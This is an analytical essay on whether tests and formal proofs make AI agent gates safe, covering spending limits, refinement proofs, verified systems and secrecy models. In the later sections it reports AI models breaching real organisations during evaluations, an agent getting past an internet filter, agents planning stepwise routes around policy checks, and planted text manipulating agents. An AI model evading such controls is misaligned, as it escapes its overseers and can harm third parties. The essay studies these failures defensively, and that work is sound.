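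These flaws mostly cause tests to reject correct code. In a gate's test suite, that is less dangerous than accepting a faulty gate, but it can still do harm, because a developer may change a correct gate to satisfy a faulty test.

Accepting a wrong patch is the more dangerous kind of mistake, and *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identified 345 wrong patches that two versions of SWE-bench had recorded as correct. Some passed because the tests were too weak, and others because the grading program misread the test logs, for instance when a test's name and its result were on different lines. A reported pass therefore also depends on the grading program, which may have faults of its own.

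OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation. A review by AI agents and a researcher found that the main problem in 4.1% of tasks was tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. Human engineers put that figure at 9.4%.

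None of these percentages applies directly to agent gates. Developers wrote most of the tests to check specific changes to ordinary software, and the benchmark's designers then used them for a different purpose. A team writing tests for a gate may do better, but it would be odd to assume so without a review, given that several experts had already reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified.

The February audit also found that every leading model OpenAI tested could recall the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, evidently from training data. If a developer asks an AI to write a gate that passes a public conformance suite, the AI may have seen the answers. Keeping some tests private would make a pass more informative.

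### What tests can prove

Tests can catch errors that no proof about a model can, because they run the compiled program on a real network with its real settings. Suppose the operator means to set the limit to 100 but types 1,000. A proof that the gate enforces whatever limit it has would still be true, but a test payment of 101 on the installed system would go through and reveal the mistake.

Testing can also be a proof when there are few enough possible inputs to test every one. If a gate's decision depends on 20 yes/no facts, such as whether a manager has approved the action, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible cases. At a tenth of a millisecond each, a tester could try them all in under two minutes. If the gate gives the right answer in every case, its decisions are proven correct, assuming that it has no memory of earlier requests, always gives the same answer to the same facts, and runs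 the same code in use as in the test.

The method quickly becomes impractical as the number of facts grows. Sixty facts give about 10^18 cases, which would take more than three million years to test at the same speed. Some designs avoid this problem. If the gate checks three separate groups of 20 facts and allows an action only when all three pass, the tester can try every case in each group, about three million in total. A short argument about how the gate combines the three results then covers all 10^18 cases.

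Exhaustive tests can replace the algebra in the proof for the repaired spending gate. If amounts are whole numbers from 1 to 100, there are 5,151 states in which spent and reserved add up to at most 100 and neither is negative. A tester can put the real code into each state and try every reservation, as well as every payment or cancellation that doesn't exceed the reserved amount, for a total of 858,500 cases. If every step leads to another of the 5,151 states, then by induction the gate stays within the limit for any number of requests. This result still depends on each step being atomic and on the code using no hidden information, such as the time of day, but it applies to the actual code and requires no proof assistant.

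### Evidence about a particular suite

A count of passing tests, such as Microsoft's 9,500, does not show whether a suite is closer to a few examples or to a proof. A buyer of the spending gate would learn more by asking how the developers chose the inputs and how many clean runs they had completed since the last code change. The buyer would also need to know which orderings the developers tried, to assess timing faults, and who holds the payment company's keys, to assess bypasses. Someone outside the team could also plant faults in a copy of the gate, including timing faults, currency faults and small code changes, and report how many the suite caught.

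For the most direct evidence, the developers could state before launch the failure rate that their tests support, such as fewer than one in a million, and then compare it with the rate in use. They would count overspends from the bank's records, because the race leaves the gate's own record looking correct. At 100,000 payments a day, three million payments take a month. If the bank's records showed no overspends in that month, they would support the same bound as three million clean tests, with the evidence coming from real requests instead of test ones.

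Much lower failure rates would take longer to confirm by testing than anyone could wait. Butler and Finelli note that the same problem limits comparisons between methods. Experiments can show whether formal verification works better than running several separately written programs and taking a vote, but only for systems that fail often enough to provide data.

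## Whether a proof about a model covers the running system

The proof for the repaired spending gate covers a model with two numbers and three kinds of step. The software that pays the bills also has a database, background jobs and a payment adapter, the code that exchanges messages with the payment company. People who require a formal model say a further proof can show that the invariant also holds in this software. People who prefer tested code doubt that any proof will cover everything that can move money. Studies of verified software mostly support the first group on code that the proofs cover and the second group on the code around it.

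### From the model to the code

The further proof relies on refinement, which Moon and Varshney used to connect two models of an agent's gate. Refinement can also connect a model to a program. Suppose the real gate keeps no running totals. It stores a table of payments in a database, and each row has an amount and a status of "approved", "paid" or "failed". The prover begins by mapping every state of this table to a state of the model:

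- **Spent** is the sum of the amounts in the paid rows.
- **Reserved** is the sum of the amounts in the approved rows.

An empty table maps to 0 and 0, which is where the model starts. For each thing the code can do to the table, the prover then looks for a matching step in the model.

| Step in the code | Effect on the model's numbers | Matching step |
|---|---|---|
| Add an approved row for an amount, if the paid and approved rows would then total at most 100 | Reserved rises by the amount | Reserve |
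| Change a row from approved to paid | The amount moves from reserved to spent | Pay |
| Change a row from approved to failed | Reserved falls by the amount | Cancel |
| Write a line to a log file | None | None needed |

Computer scientists call a step like the last one a stuttering step. It is harmless because the model simply stays where it was.

To put this more exactly, write *c* for a state of the code and *m*(*c*) for the model state it maps to. The prover has to establish two conditions:

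- If *c*₀ is the code's initial state, *m*(*c*₀) is an initial state of the model.
- Whenever the code can go from *c* to *c*′, either *m*(*c*′) = *m*(*c*) or the model permits a step from *m*(*c*) to *m*(*c*′).

Matching a run of the code to the model step by step, as in Moon and Varshney's proof, then shows that every state the code reaches maps to one the model can reach. The invariant spent + reserved ≤ 100 holds in every state the model can reach, so the paid and approved rows in the real database never total more than 100.

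Attempting such a proof can expose faults in the code. Suppose a programmer records a payment in two separate database operations, first deleting the approved row and then adding a paid row. The deletion matches a cancellation, which the model permits. But adding a paid row of 60 when nothing is reserved matches no step in the model, so the proof fails. The code is wrong because another request could reserve the same money between the two operations.

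Trace conformance checks the same condition only on the steps in recorded runs, while a refinement proof shows that it holds for every step the code can take.

### A payment that goes out twice

This mapping covers the database but not the bank account that holds the owner's money. Suppose the payment adapter resends its request if the payment company doesn't answer within 30 seconds. A programmer might add this retry to cope with an unreliable network, perhaps by switching on an option in a library. The agent now asks for one payment of 60.

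| Step | What happens | Spent in the ledger | Reserved in the ledger | Gone from the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate approves the payment and reserves 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | The adapter sends the request. The company pays, but its answer gets lost | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | The adapter sends the request again, and the company pays again | 0 | 60 | 120 |
| 4 | An answer arrives, and the gate records one payment | 60 | 0 | 120 |

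The gate has made a reservation and recorded a payment, and the model permits both. The ledger shows 60, but 120 has left the account. The gate would still approve another 40, bringing the real total to 160.

Whether refinement has failed here depends on what "spent" refers to. If it refers to the paid rows, every step still has a match and the proof is valid, but it covers only the database. If it refers to money that has left the account, the payment company's original transfer matches the model's Pay step, but the repeated transfer adds 60 to spent when nothing is left in reserve. No step in the model does that, so refinement fails. The owner cares about the account, and a proof that covers it needs facts about the payment company that aren't in the gate's code.

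The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the adapter attaches to a payment and reuses on every retry. If the company has already made a payment with that label, it returns the earlier result and pays nothing more. The retry then changes neither the account nor the model, so it becomes a stuttering step. The proof now assumes that the company honours the label for as long as the adapter might retry. It must also show that the adapter reuses the label, because a new label for each attempt would bring the fault back.

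Comparing the ledger with the bank statement would reveal the double payment, but replaying the gate's log through the model wouldn't, because the log contains the same permitted steps as a correct run.

### Accounting for every event

After a timeout, some software assumes that the payment failed and frees the money instead of paying again. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how this mistake can make agents exceed a shared budget. Suppose a coordinator has a budget of two paid calls and gives one each to workers A and B. B uses its call. A sends its request, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes that A has crashed and gives its call to B. B uses that call too, and then A's original request completes, bringing the total to three calls.

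A longer timeout wouldn't solve the problem, because the coordinator still couldn't distinguish a request that never ran from one that ran but whose reply is late. Zhu and Wang's system therefore never frees money just because time has passed. It divides the budget into six parts, which always add up to the amount issued.

| Part of the budget | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Available | Money an agent can still spend or delegate |
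| In transit | Money one agent has handed over and another hasn't yet accepted |
| Reserved | Money set aside for a request that the software hasn't released for sending |
| Quarantined | Money for a request that may have taken effect |
| Committed | Money spent on confirmed actions |
| Forfeited | Money written off because nobody can establish what happened |

The software moves money into quarantine before it sends the request. The money leaves quarantine only when a trusted receipt settles the cost, when the receiving gateway proves that it never accepted the request and never will, or when an administrator writes the money off. Under this rule, money may stay in quarantine forever.

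Zhu and Wang call the equation for the six parts "ledger conservation" and distinguish it from "effect conservation". Effect conservation requires each real action to have its own ledger entry, and the cost of confirmed actions plus the maximum cost of uncertain ones to stay within the budget. In the retry example, the ledger balances even though two payments share one reservation. Proving effect conservation requires much stronger assumptions. The agent must be unable to bypass the gateway, the gateway must recognise repeated requests, receipts must be accurate and complete, and no action may cost more than the amount reserved for it. If the only evidence of spending is the agent's own report, Zhu and Wang claim conservation only for the internal ledger.

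Zhu and Wang also prove that these results hold for a real system if each of its steps matches a step of the model or leaves the model unchanged. Whoever deploys the system has to show this for every handler, the code that responds to a kind of event. If the mapping leaves out an event (their example is a background retry outside the gateway), the theorem doesn't cover the deployment.

Zhu and Wang haven't done all of this for their own prototype. They ran it through ten scenarios and deliberately killed one of its processes nine times, and an independent checker found no violations. The checker also caught the overspend in a version that freed money after a timeout. These are good tests of the hardest moments, such as a crash between sending a payment and recording it. But they acknowledge that a finite set of runs can't replace a refinement proof, and the prototype doesn't implement transfers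 between separate stores or the merging of budgets from several agents.

An exhaustive search of one of Zhu and Wang's models covered 16,592 states and found no violation, and a JavaScript version reached the same number of states. In both, the data type gives each unit of budget exactly one location, so a search could never find a unit with two owners. A real database could easily contain that fault, with two rows that claim the same money. Zhu and Wang acknowledge this limitation and rely on a proof on paper to rule out double ownership. Another of their models, with 21 states, can represent double ownership. When they planted a fault there, the search found eight claims on four units.

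A refinement proof would expose this problem because it must account for every state the code can reach. If the model gives each unit one owner, a database in which two agents own the same unit matches no state in the model, so the prover would have to show that the code never reaches it. A team that only searches the model would never have to show this.

### Bugs in verified software

Zhu and Wang leave refinement to whoever deploys their design, but some research teams have completed machine-checked proofs about working code. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with such proofs. In a distributed system, several computers have to cooperate even when messages arrive late or machines crash. The researchers found 16 bugs through code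 review and testing. Some crashed servers, some gave users wrong results, and some invalidated the guarantees the proofs were supposed to provide.

The researchers found the bugs where the verified code connected to something else. A spending gate could have a similar fault in each of those places.

| Location | Role | Comparable fault in a spending gate |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | Unverified code that connects the proven program to the operating system and the network | The adapter sends a payment twice |
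| Specification | The statement that the developers proved | The limit leaves out fees |
| Auxiliary tools | Software that helps check and build the program | A build script reports success although the verifier crashed |

MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, adds that a specification can guarantee too little or too much. One question in the notes is whether a system guarantees that it will carry out each request at most once. The spending gate needs this guarantee from the payment company.

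The study led to an argument on a mailing list about system safety. Derek Jones (2017) posted the part of the abstract that reports the 16 bugs. José Miguel Faria (2017) replied that this might be misleading by itself. He quoted the paper's finding that the researchers found no bugs in the distributed protocols (the rules by which the computers coordinate), despite searching specifically for them during more than eight months of work. The paper contrasts this with the protocol bugs known in unverified systems, but Jones objected that the proper comparison is with systems checked by other methods.

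Jones is right that the study can't show that proof was a better use of effort than eight months of hard testing would have been. It does provide good evidence for the narrower claim that a proof about a protocol can carry over to running code, because the proven properties seem to have held there. Protocol bugs are also hard to trigger in testing, since they often need an unusual order of messages and crashes.

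Compilers show a similar pattern. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, which generates random C programs to test compilers. In three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

One of those compilers was CompCert, whose developers have a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the original. The proof didn't cover the code that reads the C program or the code that prints the finished assembly language, among other parts, so users still had to trust those. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), a post from the blog of Richard Lipton, one of the three critics of program proofs from 1979, quotes Yang and colleagues on the "middle end", the part of a compiler that rearranges a program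 to make it run faster. They had found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers but none in CompCert. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler that hadn't produced wrong code when tested with Csmith.

Fonseca and colleagues found all 16 bugs by reviewing and testing code, which supports the case for testing. The proofs also made the search easier, because the researchers could use them to see where bugs were unlikely to be. A team with a proven gate can spend most of its testing time on the adapter, the build scripts and the wording of the invariant.

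These studies cover only four verified systems, all built by specialists. An agent gate whose developers are new to formal methods may have a worse specification or a larger unverified part.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

The seL4 team set a good example by publishing its assumptions with its proof. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a refinement proof for the kernel, the central part of an operating system that controls access to memory and devices. They showed that about 8,700 lines of C do only what an abstract specification permits. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some 600 lines of assembly language were correct, and that the kernel managed the processor's caches correctly. Later work compared the compiled program with the C code, so for some processors users no longer have to trust the compiler.

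Each of these assumptions has a rough equivalent in the spending gate.

| seL4 assumption | Equivalent for the spending gate |
|---|---|
| The hardware follows its specification | The database completes each operation fully or not at all |
| The assembly code is correct | The payment adapter is correct |
| The start-up code puts the kernel in the right initial state | The gate starts with the amount that has really been spent |
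| Devices can't write to protected memory behind the kernel's back | Nobody can take money from the account except through the gate |

The assumption about start-up is easy to overlook. Suppose the gate pays out 60 in the morning, its database fails at noon, and the operator restores the previous night's backup. The gate restarts with 0 on record and lets the agent spend another 100. Every step of the code still matches the model, but the proof doesn't cover this run because the initial state is wrong. Inspecting the gate's code would not reveal the error.

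The last row concerns complete mediation. Some devices can write to a computer's memory without going through the kernel. A user who wants seL4's guarantees must disable such devices, trust them, or restrict them with special hardware.

### A proof with twelve cases

A team can also keep the model and the code consistent by verifying a function that the product runs. Dobrin and Chmiel did this in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) for a program that authorizes AI agents' actions from a separate process. They work for ARYA Labs, which makes the program, so these are the company's own results. They set out to prove that the system fails closed, meaning that an action doesn't happen if the program is unreachable or its answer is invalid.

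Dobrin and Chmiel used the solver Z3 to prove that, in every state of their model where the gate is configured to fail closed and lets an action through, the kernel allowed the action and no communication error occurred. Because this proof covers only the model, they then turned to the Rust code.

The verified function belongs to a circuit breaker, a component that stops calling a service after repeated failures. Its three inputs are the breaker's state, whether a waiting period has ended, and whether a trial call is already in progress. The state is closed in normal operation, open after failures, and half-open while the breaker tries the service again. The other two inputs are yes/no values, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible cases.

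| Breaker's state | Condition | May a call go ahead? | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Any | Yes | 4 |
| Open | The waiting period has ended | Yes | 2 |
| Open | The waiting period hasn't ended | No | 2 |
| Half-open | No trial call is in progress | Yes | 2 |
| Half-open | A trial call is in progress | No | 2 |

Dobrin and Chmiel used Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust, to show that the function never permits a call in the cases marked "No". The bound leaves nothing out because there are only twelve cases. An ordinary test can also cover all twelve, and the project includes one. The proof's main advantage is that it checks the same function the product calls, so no separate model of the decision can fall out of date.

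The proof still covers much less than the claim that the system fails closed. Other code supplies the function's inputs by reading a clock and the breaker's stored state. If the clock jumped forward an hour, that code would indicate that the waiting period had ended, and the function would permit a call too early even though it behaved as proven. Dobrin and Chmiel want to check whether the breaker still receives the kernel's true condition under heavy load. They say they have tested, but not proven, the code that evaluates policies and the code that signs and verifies authorizations. A mistake in either could let a forbidden action through without affecting the twelve cases.

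The company's experience with an earlier version of the kernel is a warning about the unproven parts. The company first wrote the kernel in Python and then translated it into Rust. Before switching to the Rust version, the team sent the same 1,000 generated requests to both versions and compared the resulting tokens, excluding four fields such as the time of issue. All 1,000 pairs matched exactly on the remaining fields. Finding no mismatches in 1,000 requests supports an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of disagreement, and only for similar requests.

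After deployment, the team began a daily comparison that replays its full collection of requests against the live Rust program through the program's real network interface. The first run found nine divergences, which an automatic check of proposed code changes had missed because it tested only a sample. The two versions differed in how they treated malformed requests, in the order of their checks, and sometimes in the decision itself. Dobrin and Chmiel sorted the divergences into outdated test expectations, faults in how the Rust program handled requests, and real errors in its logic, but don't say how many were of each kind. They say the collection had "grown" to 570 requests by the time of the paper, but don't explain how it relates to the original 1,000.

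None of this contradicts the Kani proof, which doesn't cover how the server handles requests. But a buyer who read only that the production decision function was "machine-checked" might not expect nine differences on the first day. Amazon's Cedar team also relies on daily comparisons in place of a refinement proof, but it has proved properties of its Lean model. No proofs cover the Python version of this kernel, so a match shows only that two programs agree.

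### Misconfigured test environments

Sometimes the failed assumption is about the environment rather than the gate's code or its model. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its AI models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The models were supposed to attack practice targets, but the evaluations, which went back to April, ran in misconfigured environments.

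OpenAI reported a related failure in September (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). An agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run.

Suppose each of these environments had contained a gate with a machine-checked proof that it refuses every request to an outside system. The proof would still have been true if the agent's traffic could bypass the gate, for example because someone had changed one network setting.

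These incidents show that someone has to check the network even when there is a proof about the gate. The proof is still useful, since a gate that makes wrong decisions is dangerous even on a closed network. Before each run, a script could try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and block the agent from starting if the connection succeeded. A monitor at the edge of the network could look for traffic that the gate hadn't approved. Both checks would have to run again whenever the configuration changed.

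### Settling whether a proof transfers

A single event, such as a payment on a bank statement that no step of the model accounts for, can show that a proof doesn't cover the running system. The owner can see this without reading the proof.

Showing that a proof does cover the system takes more work, and it is best to start with what the owner wants to protect. For the spending gate, that means listing everything that can take money from the account, which might include the adapter, its retry option, a monthly subscription set up last year and an administrator with the bank password. Each entry needs either a matching step in the model or evidence that it can't happen. A team that starts from the gate's code instead will probably miss the subscription.

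| Condition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The gate starts with the right numbers | At every start, the gate compares its ledger with the bank's records | The two disagree after a restart |
| Every step of the gate's code matches a step of the model | A machine-checked refinement proof for the version in use | A log contains a step that the model forbids |
| One approval leads to at most one payment | Tests with the company's practice server that lose, delay and repeat its answers | The bank shows two payments for one approval |
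| Money has no other way out | A list of everyone who can use the account, and attempts to pay from inside the agent's sandbox | The bank shows a payment without an approval |
| The verifier and build tools worked | The verifier rejects a deliberately false invariant, and a rebuild on another machine gives the same program | The false invariant passes |

Proof alone can establish only the condition in the second row. The others depend on facts about companies, machines and people, which can change even if nobody modifies the gate. A supplier should therefore name the software version, payment company and configuration for which it has checked the conditions. A buyer can test a claim like "Proven for version 2.1 with this provider, keys last reviewed on 1 October", but can't test the words "formally verified" on their own.

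Records of real failures could also show how useful these proofs are for agent gates in general. Operators of proven gates could report each breach of an invariant and which row of the table the fault belonged to. The studies of distributed systems and compilers suggest that few faults would be in the proven code. If operators of unproven gates traced most of their breaches to the gate's decision code, more gates would need proofs, but if nearly all came from retries, keys and network settings, work on those would do more good.

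## Whether the proven property is the one that matters

An agent can do serious harm even when its invariants have been proven and the proof has been shown to cover the running system, because the invariants may leave out something the owner cares about. Computer security researchers argued about this problem in the 1980s, after one of them found that a widely used formal model of secrecy allowed a system with no secrecy.

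### Bell–LaPadula and System Z

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave the first version of a mathematical model for computers that hold classified files. In its later form, every file has a classification. Every user or program has a clearance and a working level, which can't be higher than the clearance. A state of the system records these levels and who has which files open. The state is secure if it satisfies three rules:

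- **Simple security.** Nobody reads a file classified above their clearance.
- **Star property.** A program reads only files at or below its working level and adds only to files at or above it. This stops a program from reading a secret and copying it into a public file.
- **Discretionary security.** A table of permissions lists every access that is currently open.

A system is secure if all its states are. The Basic Security Theorem gives a test for this: the system must start in a secure state, and no step may leave an access open that breaks the rules in the new state. The proof is an induction like the one for the repaired spending gate. (Bell later explained that the name was a contrast with the "Complex and Sophisticated Security Theorem" they had hoped to prove.)

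Many people took Bell and LaPadula's Basic Security Theorem as a reason to trust systems based on their model. In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), McLean reversed the star property so that programs could copy secrets into public files, and proved the same theorem about the result. The induction works for almost any definition of a secure state, so it can't be evidence that a particular definition is right. McLean also pointed out that the theorem was false as published, because the definition of a secure system left out the initial state.

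System Z followed in an electronic newsletter in June 1986, and McLean (1987) describes it in full in *Reasoning About Security Models*. It starts in a secure state and has only one kind of step. When a user asks for any kind of access to a file, the system lowers all users and files to the lowest level, adds the permission to the table and opens the file. If a visitor without a clearance asks to read a secret file, the step puts both at the same level, so the simple security rule and the star property hold. The discretionary rule also holds because the permission is in the table. Every state therefore meets the model's definition of secure, even though any user can read any file.

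Some people replied "Who cares?" Others argued that the model contained more than its definition of a secure state. Some suggested that it included tranquility, the principle that a file's level doesn't change while the file is in use. McLean answered that the published model didn't include this principle and that one of its own example rules broke it. Others suggested that the example rules, written for the Multics operating system, were part of the definition. But Bell and LaPadula had called these rules "one specific solution", and an example can have features that a definition doesn't require. For instance, the point (3, 4) is five units from the origin and its coordinates add up to 7, but the coordinates of other points at that distance needn't. *The Foundations of Computer Security*, an essay written in response to System Z, adds that if a secure system has to follow the rules, somebody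 still has to say what definition of security the rules contain.

The 1973 version of the theorem assumed that levels never change, which would have excluded System Z, but the later version dropped that assumption. In 1988 Bell replied that he and LaPadula had built a model in the physicist's sense, as a description of something, while McLean had treated it as a set of axioms. This may be a fair account of what they intended, but it is little help to a buyer who chose a system because it satisfied the theorem.

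McLean concluded that a definition of security has to restrict steps as well as states, and wrote one in which no single step can both change a level and open a file. System Z fails that test, but a slower version would pass. It could lower a secret file's level while nobody had the file open, then open it in a separate step for anyone in the permission table. This might be a leak or a proper declassification, depending on who ordered it, and McLean's conditions don't specify who may lower a level.

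System Z is a good reason not to trust a theorem just because of its name. It is a weak argument against formal models, though, because McLean could construct it only after somebody had defined "secure" precisely. Nobody could have refuted a vaguer claim, such as "The system protects classified information", so decisively.

### Properties that hold because nothing happens

System Z satisfied a secrecy rule as written but defeated its purpose. A property can also hold vacuously, because the situation it covers never occurs in the model.

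Suppose the owner of the spending gate wants a manager to approve every payment over 50. To keep the search short, the modeller allows only amounts from 1 to 50. The search finds no unapproved payment over 50, but it would find none even if the gate had no approval check.

The modeller can detect this by asking two more questions.

| Question for the search | Answer the modeller wants |
|---|---|
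| Can an unapproved payment over 50 go out? | No |
| Can an unapproved request for more than 50 arrive? | Yes |
| Can an approved payment over 50 go out? | Yes |

If the answer to the second question is no, the approval rule is vacuous. If the answer to the third is no, the gate may satisfy the rule by blocking all large payments. Deliberately removing the approval check from the model would also expose the missing amounts, because the search would still find no violation.

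Proofs have a similar weakness. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, for instance because one file sets the limit at 100 and another at 1,000, a proof assistant will accept a proof of any conclusion. Whoever writes the proof can guard against this by giving one concrete state that satisfies every assumption.

Vacuity is common enough to justify the extra work. In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that typically about 20% of the formulas in the first verification runs of a new hardware design held vacuously. In their experience, a vacuous result always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

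### What a gate can and can't enforce

Some important properties can't be enforced by any gate, however well they are stated. Schneider showed that a mechanism that can only watch a system and halt it can enforce safety properties but no others. To enforce one, it has to record whatever the rule depends on. For the rule "No email to outsiders after reading a confidential file", one yes/no value is enough. It starts at "no" and changes to "yes" when the agent reads such a file, after which the gate refuses all email to outsiders.

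A gate that can only refuse actions can't enforce every safety property. "Every refund goes out within 24 hours" is a safety property because of its deadline, but the gate can't stop time from passing or make the agent send the refund. To enforce the deadline, it would need to be able to send the refund itself.

Secrecy is harder still. Suppose an agent may read a salary file and send a weekly status email, but must not reveal anything about salaries. It writes "All is well" if the director earns more than 200,000 and "All is fine" otherwise. Both emails look harmless, and the leak is visible only if somebody compares two runs whose inputs differ only in the director's salary.

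In 2008, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named requirements of this kind "hyperproperties". An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, so each run can be judged by itself. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted *sets* of runs. A simple version of secrecy for the status email requires any two runs with the same public inputs to produce the same emails, even if the salaries differ. A limit on average response time is also a hyperproperty, since no single slow run breaks it.

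A formal model can handle some requirements that a gate can't. The modeller puts two copies of the system side by side, gives them the same public inputs but different salaries, and checks the invariant "Both copies have sent the same emails". This makes the search larger, because a system with 1,000 states has up to a million pairs of states.

A gate has to enforce something stricter instead, such as a ban on all outside email once the agent has read the salary file. Tether's labels work this way. The stricter rule prevents the leak but also blocks harmless status emails.

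A refinement proof also may not guarantee that code keeps a secret the model keeps. Suppose the model lets the agent use either wording whatever the salary, so a reader of the email learns nothing about it. A program that chooses the wording by salary still matches the model at every step, because the model permits both choices. The refinement proof would succeed even though the program reveals salary information.

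### Harmless steps and forbidden results

Many of the rules that organisations want for agents are easier to check than secrecy, because one run is enough to reveal a breach. They can still be difficult because each action in the run may be acceptable on its own, as in the example of the confidential file and the outside email.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* defines a policy as a function with four inputs: the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed action, and a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the action would break the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. The shared record is needed for rules such as a barrier between a bank's advisers and its traders, because two agents can break such a rule together while each stays within its own permissions.

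The paper's example policies also show how easily a rule precise enough for formal proof can miss its purpose, leaving the proof of little use. One policy blocks a high-risk agent's external actions unless a human approval appears among its earlier steps. As written, a manager's approval of a harmless email to a supplier would also permit a later email to a competitor. Another requires a check for personal data before the agent uses such data, but the rule is satisfied once the check has taken place, whatever the result.

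*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that involve no attacker. An agent that manages a 5G network moves capacity away from the emergency services a little at a time. Each change passes its own check, but eventually the network can't restore their service within the required time. A hospital agent brings forward several discharges, each for a good reason, and together they break a rule about how long patients stay under observation.

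The obvious fix is to apply the invariant to the total instead of the single action, as a spending limit does. That works if somebody knows which total matters. The 5G rule also requires a model that predicts how fast the network can recover, because to guarantee a recovery time, the gate has to refuse a change while recovery is still possible. Lotfi and colleagues present a research agenda and no experiments, so their examples show that the problem can arise, but not how often.

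*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (March 2026) leaves open a harder case, in which an agent learns how the policies work and plans a series of low-scoring steps towards a forbidden result. The paper treats the assumption that agents of the time would not plan this way as reasonable but fragile. The OpenAI agent that got past an internet filter in September makes that assumption look more fragile.

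Other requirements, such as truthfulness, don't depend on sequences. A gate can check that an action is an email, that the recipient is a customer and that a manager has approved it. These checks don't show whether the email is true or whether the agent means to mislead, because an honest answer and a fraudulent one can have the same type, recipient and length. Moon and Varshney's containment proof doesn't cover the content of permitted actions, so a designer who wants truthfulness has to pursue it by other means, such as comparing a stated price with the price list. That comparison lets a gate catch false prices, but not other false statements.

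### Seven invariants for payments that nobody can reverse

Yin (2026), in *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, deals with this problem by separating what the user meant from what the system did. The system lets an agent move money on blockchains, where nobody can reverse a completed transfer. Before a transfer, it shows a preview of the wallet, blockchain, address, asset type and amount. Yin sets out to prove execution fidelity, which means that a session has either no effect or exactly the previewed effect, exactly once.

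This can fail in three ways: something other than the previewed transfer happens, the system alters the transfer to fit changed circumstances, or the transfer happens twice. Yin derives seven invariants from these failures.

| Invariant | Fault it should prevent |
|---|---|
| The system releases no signing key until it has confirmation of the exact preview | A transfer that the system never previewed |
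| Just before signing, the system checks the balance on the blockchain itself | A transfer that no longer fits the available money |
| If the system can't observe the outcome, it reports uncertainty and not failure | A false failure report that leads to a second payment |
| The system never reports success for a transfer it can't find on the blockchain | A false success report |
| Automated callers act only within the permissions the user has granted | A transfer by a caller without authority |
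| An agent retries only after confirming that the first attempt had no effect | A second payment by the agent |
| If the same request arrives again within 30 seconds, the system repeats its earlier answer | A second payment because of a network retry |

One such second payment happened on 30 April. An agent that was supposed to exchange 200 USDT, a digital dollar, for bitcoin received a false report of failure, tried again and exchanged 400 in total. The rule about retries dates from that week.

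The proof seems to leave a gap in the same place. It covers a retry after the first transfer has reached the blockchain. But a transfer can be delayed, as in Zhu and Wang's example of a late reply. The agent might check the blockchain, find no transfer and pay again, and then both transfers might complete. To close the gap, the system would need proof that the first transfer can never complete, or a blockchain that accepts only one of the two.

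Yin tested language models with and without the system's safeguards on 60 prompts written to provoke known failures. With Claude, the pass rate was 81.7% with the safeguards and 10.2% without them. With a MiniMax model, the rates were 86.7% and 10.0%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, they were much closer, at 60.0% and 56.7%, because that model declined to make a transfer on 46 of the 60 prompts even without the safeguards. A supplier could therefore make the same safeguards look essential or nearly useless by choosing which model to test them with.

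Even the large differences are hard to interpret. The runs without safeguards recorded only whether the model proposed a transfer, and gave it no chance to reconsider. The scoring also counted any refusal as a pass unless the expected result was a completed transfer, and Yin did not measure how often the system refuses ordinary requests. In the live system, 28 of 87 scheduled purchases succeeded. The agent passed another 28 to a person, 21 ended in errors and 10 in safety stops. None of the 87 resulted in a double payment, but there were fewer chances for one because only about a third of the purchases were completed.

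Execution fidelity also permits a good deal of loss, most of which Yin points out:

- **Misunderstood requests.** If the user is away, an agent with permission to make transfers can turn "send one unit" into a transfer of ten. The preview shows ten, ten go out, and the property holds.
- **Late repeats.** A repeated request that arrives after the 30 seconds starts a new session. The user pays twice, and each session is faithful to its preview.
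- **Unfinished plans.** The agent exchanges one currency for another and then fails to move the result where the user wanted it.
- **Manipulated agents.** Planted text in a news feed can persuade an agent to misuse the permissions it has. A break-in at the service that runs the agents would expose the permissions of all of them.
- **Other traders.** Someone who spots a pending trade can buy first, push up the price and sell at a profit.

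Yin says that no software layer can decide whether a preview matches what the user meant. The aim is to reduce that question to a short preview that a person can check in a second. This is a real gain when somebody checks the preview, but nobody does when an agent works while the user is away.

### Errors that PerMIT's proofs exposed

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, went further and had Lean check their main proofs. PerMIT protects an agent's long-term memory, where an attacker may have planted instructions through a web page or a file. It trusts only text the user typed and exact values that a person or an automated verifier has confirmed at a gate. The agent gets everything else as a handle, a label it can pass along without reading the content behind it.

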